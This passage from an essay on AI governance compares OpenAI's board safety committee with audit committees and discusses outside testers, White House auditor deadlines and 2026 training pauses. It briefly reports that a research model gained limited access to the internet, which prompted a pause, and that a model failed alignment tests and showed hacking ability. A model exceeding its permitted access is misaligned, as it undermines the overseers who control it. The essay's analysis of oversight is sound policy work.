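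These testers can run experiments on the models, so they depend less on prepared papers than directors do. But their work may be shaped by whom they want to please. Accounting firms bidding for an audit courted management even when the law gave the choice to the audit committee. OpenAI's testers will be more useful to the committee if its members help choose them, receive their findings directly, and can keep testers whom executives dislike.

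### Who decided to stop in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work three times between August and October 2026, but this alone doesn't show that the committee intervened. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

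OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause at a staff meeting. He was talking about coordinating one with rival companies, so his remarks do not establish who ordered the later pause.

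In late September, OpenAI also chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

These accounts attribute the decisions to OpenAI or its executives and do not establish what the committee did. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releasing models. But executives do not need a committee's permission to hold a model back. The members might have demanded that GPT-6.1 Astra be withheld, agreed with a decision Jain's team had already made, or learned of the decision afterwards.

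The first possibility would be strong evidence of substantive oversight. The second could be too, if executives held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. Quiet audit committee meetings are ambiguous for the same reason.

### White House deadlines and the law

The US government has since pushed AI companies towards arrangements like those in financial reporting. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies made in September.

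The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but executives will choose a firm before anyone knows exactly what it should check. The commitments, as reported, also leave open whether the auditor answers to management or to independent directors, a question that caused much trouble in accounting.

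An internal safety team is closer to internal audit than to a board committee, and the executives who want to release a model may set the team's budget and its managers' pay. OpenAI already has safety staff, so the commitment may change less there than at a company that has to build a team.

Existing obligations do not create a general duty to have a board safety committee. The Delaware and California terms bind only OpenAI. California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published safety framework, so a company's exposure to penalties depends partly on how much it chose to promise. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet such rules. It says that this and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, but the critics consider the newer document narrower and weaker.

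### Would a mandatory committee have the same weaknesses?

Research on audit committees suggests that if Congress required every large AI company to have a board safety committee, many of these committees would let management set the agenda, have too little time, and rely on executives to explain the evidence. OpenAI's experience gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it.

The strongest reason to expect ceremonial oversight is that directors may depend on the safety team for technical judgments. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies could recruit from a large supply of retired accountants, but few outsiders know how to judge the tests of an advanced AI model, and many of those who do have worked for an AI company. If the six companies in the White House agreement each needed three directors with the necessary knowledge and no ties that could compromise their independence, they would have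 to find 18 such people. Some companies would probably settle for distinguished people who had to take the safety team's word for most things.

Fast releases would make this worse. A member who does not understand a test needs time to learn about it, and she may not have much time if the company releases a model every month or two. A law could require quarterly meetings, but companies could comply by holding four short ones. Meyer and Rowan would also expect companies to copy the structure the law described, as many British boards did after the Cadbury report. OpenAI's committee got its present terms through months of negotiation with two attorneys general, and its critics follow it closely. A committee set up from a template might face much less scrutiny.

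The committee's power to halt a release is the main reason for optimism. An audit committee that doubts an estimate usually argues over a number, while a safety committee could keep a product off the market, so executives have a good reason to answer its questions early. But executives will soon stop worrying about a power that members never use, and Enron's directors also had the authority to end Fastow's partnerships. Kolter's two formal requests are therefore important, even though few details about them are available.

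A safety committee may also have better informants than an audit committee. The dismissed researchers wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Hundreds of accountants probably wouldn't sign a petition about estimates of product returns. Staff who care this much may tell directors things that executives leave out, if the company protects them.

Outside testing could help even more, because two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and compare results. If executives report 12 successes out of 50 and an independent tester reports 31, even a director without technical training can ask why. This safeguard fails if the company limits the tester's access or executives choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass them.

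The prediction seems right about briefings and agendas, at least for companies that do only what the law requires. It is less convincing about time, because a committee that can delay a release can give itself more time. A law that only required a committee to exist would do little. It would help more if the law let the committee hire the outside testers, meet safety staff without executives present, and see every safety recommendation that executives rejected.

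The law could also make companies publish how many releases the committee had delayed and for how long. The number of delays alone reveals very little, and Kolter has already given it in open court, though executives might still object that these disclosures would expose commercial secrets.
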